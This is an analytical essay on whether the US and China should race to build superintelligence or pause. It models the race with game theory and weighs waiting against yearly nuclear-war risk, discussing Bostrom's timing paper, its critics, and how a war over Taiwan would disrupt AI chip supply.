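At 20 per cent, a country whose rival has paused gets 0 by pausing too and −10 by racing, so it no longer wants to cheat. But if the rival races, the country still does better by racing (−18) than by pausing (−26). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but only if the other does.

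The game changes when racing against a paused rival stops being worthwhile. If a safe win is worth *W*, a catastrophe costs *D* and the chance of losing control is *p*, this happens when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

In the example, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 per cent. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 per cent, and if the two are equal, it is 50 per cent. Much of the disagreement between racers and their opponents is about how likely a loss of control is and how bad it would be compared with winning.

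The post correctly notes that fear of losing the race does not affect the threshold, but this fear does affect how much the two countries must trust each other. If defeat counts as a loss of 50 instead of 10, the game at a 20 per cent risk is still a stag hunt, but each side must be at least 71 per cent confident that the other will pause, up from 44 per cent. Officials who describe defeat as enslavement therefore make a pause harder to reach, even if they accept that superintelligence is dangerous.

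Pausing can also be a country's best choice whatever its rival does. The example assumes that only the first system can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the loser finishes its own system later and has a separate 20 per cent chance of losing control of it. If both countries race, the chance that at least one system escapes control is then 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, and each country can expect 0.36 × (−90) = −32.4. A country that drops out does better, at −26, because its withdrawal removes one of the two dangerous projects.

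Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find all three kinds of game in a single model. They assume that a country which races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race.
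- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

The results are less encouraging when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both followed the same policy. When a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a win is good, the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it, which is what American supporters of racing fear.

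The model probably makes pausing look too attractive, because a country that pauses can still win. Pausing there means developing superintelligence with every precaution, not stopping. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, co-wrote it. But its central point doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it is consistent with work by researchers who are not campaigning for a pause. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

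A government that fears extinction may still race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that Washington is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. But Washington can partly control the 20 per cent risk. If an agreement reduced that risk to 5 per cent, Washington would have reason to stop on the same logic.

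### Is there a race at all?

Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI range from a few months to about a year. Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (August 2024) put China about a year behind on public benchmarks, and the AI Futures Project's more recent estimate is similar. But a single advance can spread much faster. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about the method, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

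Some of this catching up uses American models directly through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Werner thought Chinese laboratories knew nearly as much as American ones about how to build the best models, and that the main American advantage was in money, hardware and engineering. A rival can copy an idea in months but would need longer to acquire a large stock of advanced chips.

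A small gap does not show that both governments are racing to superintelligence. China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, so Beijing wants to compete. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in industry, science and public services. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Xi himself has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Wu's roadmap shows that at least one large Chinese company, Alibaba, aims to build superintelligence, but the Chinese government may not share that goal.

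The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly relaxed its controls on chip exports, and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If it expected the first superintelligence to decide the world's future, it would presumably not let its rival buy these chips.

Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that AI competition is not really a race. It has no finish line, and because knowledge leaks, a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals speed up too. They don't expect early success to secure a market either, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper or better model. An AI that improves itself could produce a lasting lead, but only if the gains keep compounding, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. They conclude that an American lead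 is worth having in the same way as a lead in any other major industry, but doesn't justify giving up ordinary regulation.

Prasad and Welch agree that the race has no finish line and think this makes staying ahead more important, so pointing it out doesn't answer them. A better objection is that knowledge leaks, which suggests that the United States can't gain a large lead simply by hurrying. Companies are plainly racing one another to AGI, and some of them say so. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win. The evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence is much weaker.

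American talk of a race could still start one. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the winner would dominate them permanently, they would have good reason to join in, and American officials would then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they had been right.

### What critics say about trying to win

The idea of a race is useful to companies that want light regulation. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing on AI in May 2025, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Industry groups used the same argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Werner observes that AI companies, which had earlier promised to benefit all humanity, began to emphasise China as they sought government support for new infrastructure.

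The argument for racing could be true even though it serves the companies that make it, and Werner thinks that executives such as Altman and Amodei sincerely believe the winner will take all. But the companies know more than the government about how close they are to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier interest groups that used privileged information to exaggerate foreign threats. Congress should at least want independent evidence before it exempts the companies from rules because of their own warnings.

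Some people want to race for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to "get safety right" and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. But even a one-year lead might not be enough. In Gan's scenario for safety research, a country that spent a four-month lead entirely on safety would still face about 22 times the acceptable risk, and one that spent a one-year lead this way would face about three times the acceptable risk. The government would also have to notice when to slow down and be willing to, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

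Prasad and Welch expect a large American lead to deter Xi, but their own examples suggest that it could frighten him into acting. Their historical cases of "now or never" thinking are about governments that expected their position to get worse, such as Japan's in 1941. By the same logic, China might attack before a growing American lead became decisive.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that if superintelligence would give a country complete military superiority, building it could endanger that country. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, which would make it much easier for them to end American democracy in a coup.

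### How the racers answer

Supporters of racing can point out that some leads last. Arbel and Tokson concede that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades, because competitors need factories, capital and practical experience as well as ideas. If AI depends on chips in the same way, the United States may be able to protect its lead by tightening export controls, even though its methods leak to rivals. This is a better argument for keeping chips from China than for speeding up American laboratories.

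They can also reply that a short lead is better than none. In Gan's scenario, four months of safety work still cuts the risk by more than half, and an American government could not choose to spend those months on safety if China were ahead. This is a fair answer to critics who say that a lead adds little safety, but it holds only if racing creates more time for safety work than it takes away.

China's public statements offer limited reassurance, since a government planning a secret programme would say much the same things. Even if China isn't racing today, supporters of racing can argue that it could use methods it already understands to start quickly if the United States stopped.

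Many racers would dispute the payoffs as well. Someone who thinks developers have a 99 per cent chance of keeping control is still in a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Readers of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that winning might be worth far more than the post assumes, for instance to a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing. If a safe win were as good as a catastrophe is bad, racing would be worthwhile until the chance of losing control reached 50 per cent. Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment expresses a similar judgement. He may be right, but he gave no estimate of either risk, and it is hard to judge whether one outweighs the other without some idea of their sizes.

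The best argument for racing starts from the premise that the race is a stag hunt, in which each government would gladly stop if its rival did. Each will still race if it expects the other to cheat, and Ash thinks any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification need not be perfect, because the worse a race would be for both sides, the less confidence each needs in the other. In the example, if the chance of losing control is 20 per cent, each government needs to be only 44 per cent sure that its rival will stop. If the chance is 12 per cent, it needs to be at least 81 per cent sure, and it has good reason to distrust that rival.

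## Whether waiting is safer: AI risk compared with nuclear risk

In the payoff tables for the race, neither the United States nor China loses anything if both pause. Supporters of a truce would dispute that, because both countries keep their nuclear weapons during the pause. A longer pause gives safety researchers more time, but it also leaves more time for a nuclear war to start. Which effect is larger depends on three numbers that nobody knows well.

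### A rule for when to wait

Let *r* be the yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe, *P* the chance that deploying AGI now would cause a catastrophe, and *d* the proportion by which safety work reduces *P* each year. Suppose that the two catastrophes are equally bad and that a successful AGI would permanently end the nuclear danger, as Macias hopes.

If humanity waits a year, the AI risk falls by about *dP*. In return it accepts a year of nuclear risk. That year only matters if AGI would have gone well, since otherwise a catastrophe was coming anyway, so the cost is *r*(1 − *P*). Waiting therefore pays when

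*dP* > *r*(1 − *P*), or *P* > *r* / (*r* + *d*).

The same rule follows from the chance of getting through both dangers if humanity deploys AGI after *t* years, which is

e^(−*rt*) × (1 − *P*e^(−*dt*)).

This chance rises with *t* until the remaining AI risk has fallen to *r*/(*r* + *d*), and then declines. When the risks are small, waiting helps only if *P* is larger than roughly *r*/*d*. If *d* is 10 per cent, waiting helps while the AI risk is more than about ten times the yearly nuclear risk.

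If *P* and *d* are 10 per cent and *r* is 0.5 per cent, the threshold is 0.005/0.105, or about 4.8 per cent, and the AI risk takes about 7.4 years to fall that far. Waiting that long reduces the combined chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to about 8.2 per cent. A six-month wait would reduce it to about 9.7 per cent.

If safety work removes only 2 per cent of the risk each year, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The AI risk is already below that, so waiting is never safer.

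Now suppose that a nuclear war is only a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe, because most of humanity might survive it. A simple way to include this is to cut *r* to 0.05 per cent. The threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent, and waiting pays for about 30 years. This table gives the best waiting time for other values, with *P* starting at 10 per cent:

| Yearly nuclear risk, weighted by how bad war is | *d* = 2% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 30% |
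|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 0.5% | None | 7.4 years | 6 years |
| 0.1% | 37 years | 23 years | 11 years |
| 0.05% | 71 years | 30 years | 14 years |

Faster safety work can make the best waiting time longer or shorter. Waiting achieves too little to justify the nuclear risk if the work is very slow, but if it is fast, researchers finish most of it early and have less reason to keep waiting.

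Nobody can deploy AGI yet, so the rule applies from the day somebody can. Pausing research before then delays that day, which helps only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

### What the answers depend on

The seven-year wait depends on safety researchers removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year, and they might remove much more or much less. In Gan's scenario, the risk halves every 2.9 months if a laboratory devotes all its compute to safety. The rule would then give a wait of less than a year and a half.

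The advice to deploy at once when *d* is 2 per cent depends on AGI ending the nuclear danger. If AGI would leave that danger unchanged, humanity would face the same nuclear risk whether it waited or not, so waiting would be safer for as long as safety work achieved anything. If AGI would halve the danger, the relevant *r* is the half it removes. With *r* at 0.25 per cent, the best wait in the main example is about 14 years.

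The thirty-year wait depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, which is partly a moral question. Multiplying *r* by a tenth is exactly right if one war in ten permanently ruins humanity's prospects and the other nine do no lasting harm. Someone who also counts the people killed in those nine will want a weight larger than a tenth.

If safety research stalls completely, *d* is zero and the threshold becomes 100 per cent. Humanity should then deploy AGI however dangerous it is, because a constant nuclear risk would eventually destroy everyone. This is a mathematical version of Macias's gamble. It rests on the strong assumption that nobody will find another way to reduce the nuclear risk, even over centuries.

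A government may also accept more AI risk than humanity should. If its leaders think their own country has a 2 per cent chance of destruction each year, and *d* is 10 per cent, their threshold is about 17 per cent. They would deploy AGI at a 10 per cent risk, while the rest of the world would want them to wait.

### How likely is nuclear war?

Rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and have gone 77 years without a nuclear war. If the yearly risk had been 1 per cent throughout, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been 46 per cent. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent it would have been 93 per cent, and at 4 per cent only 4 per cent. The record is decent evidence against a yearly risk of 4 per cent or more, but not enough to determine whether the risk is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

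Some researchers break the path to war into steps. Hellman (2008), in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, and assumed that a third of such events would do so. He then gave two further steps a 10 to 50 per cent chance each: that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this first use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of full-scale war of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. The whole range comes from the last two steps, which are guesses.

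Other estimates come from forecasters. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, exchanged arguments and revised their estimates. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports forecasts of a smaller catastrophe by a nearer date. The yearly figures below are each median forecast spread evenly over its period.

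| Source | Event | Forecast | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | – | 0.02–0.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| Karger and colleagues, nuclear specialists | Same | 8% | 0.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
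| Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear specialists | Same | 5% | 0.24% |

The 0.5 per cent in the main example is at the top of this range. It is not absurd, especially now that New START has expired, but the forecasters' figures would favour much longer waits. Those figures are also weak evidence. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting events over eight decades. Specialists know more about nuclear weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war are probably more likely to make a career of studying it, which may bias their estimates upwards.

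### How many people would survive?

Blast, burns and radiation could kill hundreds of millions of people in a large nuclear war. Estimates in the billions depend on the theory of nuclear winter, in which sunlight warms the smoke from burning cities and lifts it into the stratosphere. The smoke would stay there for years because no rain falls at that height to wash it out, so the ground would cool and harvests would fail. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled how several amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries. They found that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan.

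The main dispute is over the amount of soot. Reisner and colleagues (2018), a team at Los Alamos, simulated the fire from a single bomb in detail and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so a regional war would cool the climate very little. Defenders of the nuclear winter theory replied that the team had chosen a suburban area with too little to burn and had simulated the fire for too short a time. Smoke from large forest fires has since risen into the stratosphere much as the theory predicts. But those fires sent up about a million tonnes at most, compared with 150 million in the worst war in Xia and colleagues' study, and a proper test of the theory would require burning a city.

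The death toll also depends on what survivors do. Far fewer people would starve if governments shared food, fed grain to people instead of animals and planted hardier crops, but more would starve if they hoarded food or kept fighting.

A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would leave about 3 billion alive, so if only deaths count, it would be about 60 per cent as bad as extinction. Weighting *r* accordingly gives 0.3 per cent a year in the main example and a wait of about 12 years. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should instead use the chance that civilisation never recovers, which is probably much smaller. The superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at about 0.07 per cent, roughly a fiftieth of the chance they gave to a nuclear catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), offered rough personal estimates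 of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century: about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours.

Nobody has seen an industrial civilisation recover from such a war, so all these figures are speculative. Macias warns that militarised survivors might build a worse AGI. This is a reason to give the war more weight, though nobody has quantified the effect.

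### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent. A different group was asked only about such catastrophes resulting from humans losing control of AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because it covers only some of the same outcomes. The wording of the questions evidently influenced the answers as much as the respondents' knowledge of AI did.

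Only about 15 per cent of the researchers sent the survey responded. Building AI systems also gives researchers little practice at predicting how those systems will affect society. Still, the survey is decent evidence that fear of a catastrophe is common in the field.

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The groups argued for months without converging. The superforecasters still thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone, but they thought nuclear war was more likely to kill a tenth of humanity, at 4 per cent against about 2 per cent for AI. People who accept the same forecasts can therefore disagree about which danger is greater, depending on whether they are thinking about extinction or mass death.

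A low estimate of AI risk doesn't by itself favour hurrying either, because it has to be compared with the nuclear risk. If only extinction counts and *d* is 10 per cent, the superforecasters' figures imply a wait of nearly 37 years. The calculation is rough, since their AI figure includes the possibility that nobody builds AGI by 2100.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses similar mathematics but reaches a conclusion much less favourable to waiting. He considers only people alive now and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with fatal heart disease. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

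His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

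(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows for delay. Before launch, people die at a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year, or 1 in 40. This background mortality has the role that nuclear risk has in the rule above, though people still die occasionally after a successful launch. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after it, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

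(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *d*).

With *d* at 10 per cent, that is about 19 per cent. Someone who starts with an AI risk of 50 per cent should wait 9.4 years. At 20 per cent the wait falls to eight months, and at 10 per cent they should launch immediately. In the nuclear example above, the same 10 per cent justified a wait of more than seven years.

Almost all of the difference comes from ordinary causes of death, such as ageing and disease. Adding a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone would raise Bostrom's threshold only from about 19 per cent to about 22 per cent. If medicine ended ageing and disease without AGI, and nuclear war were the main remaining danger, the threshold would fall to about 5 per cent. Readers who cite the paper to support suspending great-power rivalry instead of AI research are therefore relying on an argument that is mostly about death from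 old age.

The constant death rate also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. At 2.5 per cent, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but at the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million would. The actual number is lower because most people alive today are fairly young and will probably live for decades. Using the actual rate, which is under 0.8 per cent a year, lowers the initial threshold to about 6 per cent. Someone who puts the AI risk at 10 per cent should then wait a few years, even on Bostrom's moral assumptions.

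In Bostrom's model, if people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. But while safety work is making progress, even an infinitely good future justifies only a limited risk, according to an appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. With the death rate and discount rate just given and *d* at 10 per cent, the highest acceptable risk is roughly a third.

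The paper's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects moderate safety progress until AGI exists, because researchers have to work without the system that matters most. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes safety progress will then be very fast for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. He would base the length of the pause on test results.

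This gives little support to the pause that FLI requested in 2023, which would have come well before AGI. Bostrom warns that people may conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one. But he is open to some agreements. If American and Chinese laboratories were equally advanced when dangerous systems were near, he thinks the two countries might both suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

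### Whose lives count?

The obvious objection is that AI could also prevent future generations from existing. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled humanity's whole future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse considering only existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one and wanted to find out what follows from it. His critics answered that he drops this qualification when it matters, for example when he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

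The result is very sensitive to this restriction. Another reader rebuilt the model and assumed people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a risk that started at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, the launch moved from eight months to 11 years away. By then the AI risk would be about 6 per cent, and the people making the sacrifice could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

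The same reader compared the go/no-go model's 97 per cent limit with a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Both give the same average life expectancy, but the second leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the limit shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he hadn't called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. He also thought that deliberately killing people might be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. His reply is a fair defence of the model, but it implies that average life expectancy is a poor guide to what people should do.

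The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his thinking about AI, is harsher. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom first published the case for hurrying and left the interests of future generations for a later paper, which may come too late. He also complains that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

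Häggström points out that Bostrom's tables sometimes recommend immediate launch at a risk of 95 per cent. In Bostrom's basic timing model, however, this happens only when safety work makes no progress and waiting would therefore achieve nothing.

Häggström's objection about consent is harder to answer. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everyone. Häggström concedes that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that analysing the options can inform a decision whoever has the right to make it. He also expected the actual decision to come from processes that are far from ideal. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a laboratory permission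 to act on the result.

Readers also wanted to know how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom shows that such life extension could justify a much longer wait, but he doesn't estimate its probability. In a comment that appears to be his, he says that progress against ageing has been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also says there that nuclear war could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity eventually recovered, and that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, their interests would favour a much slower and more cautious pace. A lasting truce would provide some of that collective safety.

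### The nuclear risk is not fixed

So far *r* has been a constant that nobody can influence, but economists who model these dangers have started to drop that assumption. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) separates state risk from step risk, which it calls transition risk, and considers state risk with and without a policy response. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends working on AI safety and governance while reducing every other source of existential risk. In the terms used here, that means raising *d* and lowering *r*, which improves humanity's chances whatever date it chooses for AGI.

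Conclusions about the best pause can also change because of coding errors. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended an economic model of AI to allow for a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of best pauses. After the correction, a pause was optimal in some cases where the original results had shown no pause to be best.

The race to AGI could itself change *r*, by making rivals more afraid of each other or by giving them better ways to avoid a war. The choice of when to deploy depends on the nuclear risk while humanity waits. If a pause that both sides could verify calmed them enough to lower *r* from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent, the best wait in the main example would grow from about 7 years to 12. If each side suspected the other of cheating and *r* rose to 2 per cent, the best wait would be zero.

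The effect of a pause also depends on when it begins. Suppose the two years before AGI are especially dangerous whenever they come, because each side fears that the other is about to win. Postponing AGI by a decade before those two years begin would only postpone them, so their danger is no reason to prefer an earlier or later date. But a pause that began during them would prolong the most dangerous period.

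Bostrom's pause would begin at about that point, when he expects safety work to be fastest. Suppose that tension raises the nuclear risk to 3 per cent a year, six times the original figure, while access to the finished system raises *d* to 100 per cent, so the AI risk falls by about 63 per cent in a year. If the AI risk starts at 10 per cent, a pause of about 15 months is still safer than deploying at once. If *d* stays at 10 per cent, waiting is safer only when the AI risk is above about 23 per cent, so at 10 per cent it is safer to deploy at once.

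## What rivalry and war would do to AI progress

The rule for waiting assumes that people choose when AGI arrives. A war could delay it without anyone deciding to, which is partly why some supporters of a truce object to rivalry. Their concern is well founded for Taiwan, where a war would almost certainly slow AI, but an arms race without a war could easily speed it up.

### Why so much depends on Taiwan

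In an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200, logic dies do the calculations, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the numbers the dies work on, and a packaging process called CoWoS joins them. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their own chips but rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the dies.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips differ widely. Bloomberg Economics put it at 62 per cent in a report that Insurance Journal (2026) carried in February. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* gives about 90 per cent, and Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts TSMC's share alone at more than 90 per cent. These sources probably define "most advanced" differently, since Samsung and Intel make chips a little behind TSMC's best. The higher figures are the better guide for AI because the main designers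 of AI chips depend heavily on TSMC.

CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were scarcer than logic dies in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM that year, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. If Taiwan's 62 per cent of logic production disappeared, the remaining 38 per cent would still be about three times what those four companies used, and they could in principle outbid phone makers for it. But moving a chip to a different manufacturer requires a redesign that can take more than a year, and TSMC has done most of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan.

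Other parts of the supply chain are just as concentrated. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, reports that memory fell from 11.8 per cent of Taiwan's chip output in 2014 to 3 per cent in 2025, which leaves Taiwan heavily dependent on South Korea. A blockade could therefore stop AI chip production without damaging any factories, because TSMC would run out of imported parts and materials.

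The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 per cent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan has called a different target, moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity to the United States, "impossible", according to the Stimson Center. New factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A replacement plant ordered after a war might take as long, or longer if several countries were competing for ASML's machines.

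### How much a blockade or a war would delay AI

Bloomberg's economists modelled what a crisis would do to economic output in its first year:

| Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China over Taiwan | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% | −40% |
| Full blockade lasting a year | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% | −12.5% |
| Higher tension, no major crisis | −0.2% | −0.6% | −0.2% | – |

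The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. The economists base their assumption of a 40 per cent loss for Taiwan on other modern wars. They also assume that neither side attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons, and that factories which need chips cut their output in line with the supply. Under these assumptions, production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75 per cent in the war and 60 per cent in the blockade.

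In a blockade, companies would use up their stocks of chips within weeks. If Taiwan's factories stood idle during the blockade, they could need months to resume exports afterwards. A war might destroy the factories, since many military targets are close to them. China could also cut off the factories' power with cyberattacks, and engineers might refuse to work under siege.

As a rough calculation, suppose the world's stock of AI chips normally doubles every year, from 100 units to 200 and then 400, and a war reduces deliveries for two years. If deliveries fall by 60 per cent, the stock reaches 220 instead of 400, which puts it about ten months behind its normal growth. If they fall by 90 per cent, it reaches 130 and is about nineteen months behind.

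Either delay is longer than the six months FLI asked for in 2023. AI progress would be delayed less than chip supply, because researchers would keep finding better methods and laboratories could train on chips that would otherwise serve customers. But armed forces might requisition some of the chips, and investors might panic. The largest American technology companies make up more than 30 per cent of the S&P 500, and Insurance Journal's report warns that a market crash and a slump in investment could make the damage worse than the model implies. Laboratories that depend on raising money every year might then be unable to pay even for the chips still available.

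The danger to AI progress is real, but the report puts a low probability on both war and a full blockade for now, and rates higher tension as its most likely scenario. If the chance of war were 2 per cent a year, which is again an invented figure, a nineteen-month delay would amount to an expected delay of about 12 days for each year of rivalry.

### Restrictions on chips, minerals and people

Washington has tightened and relaxed its controls on chip sales to China several times since October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, estimates that they will cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars over a decade. That total is hard to check. A smaller, measured cost is the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took in one quarter of 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules.

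Chinese companies built strong models despite the controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, another design weakened for the Chinese market. The controls may still have limited DeepSeek, but nobody knows what it would have built with more chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and favours the controls, so Clark isn't neutral, but his point is plausible.

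Critics of the controls argue that they spur China to make its own chips, and The Cairo Review points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the country's whole semiconductor supply chain. China wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so the controls aren't the only cause, but they did give Huawei many customers who could no longer buy the best American chips. Losing those chips probably slows Chinese AI in the short run because the substitutes are worse, though the controls could eventually leave China with an industry that Washington can't cut off.

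Russia, for example, has no good substitutes. In 2021, the Russian internet company Yandex's most powerful supercomputer, Chervonenkis, ranked nineteenth in the world. Sanctions have since prevented Yandex from upgrading it, and by October 2026 it had fallen to 101st, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. A Kremlin-aligned university has estimated that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Sanctions are only part of the reason. Many engineers left after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia started with much less money and manufacturing than China.

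China has retaliated against American controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets and electronics. It announced much broader restrictions in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after reaching a trade deal with Trump. Bloomberg's economists expect China to ban these exports immediately in a war, but they left the effect of a ban out of their estimates.

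Rivalry also leads governments to spend money on chip factories they would not otherwise need. Haver Analytics reports that American factories for older types of chip cost about 10 per cent more to build than Taiwanese ones and up to 35 per cent more to run. This makes chips more expensive and slows AI slightly in peacetime, but the extra factories would be valuable if Taiwan's stopped production.

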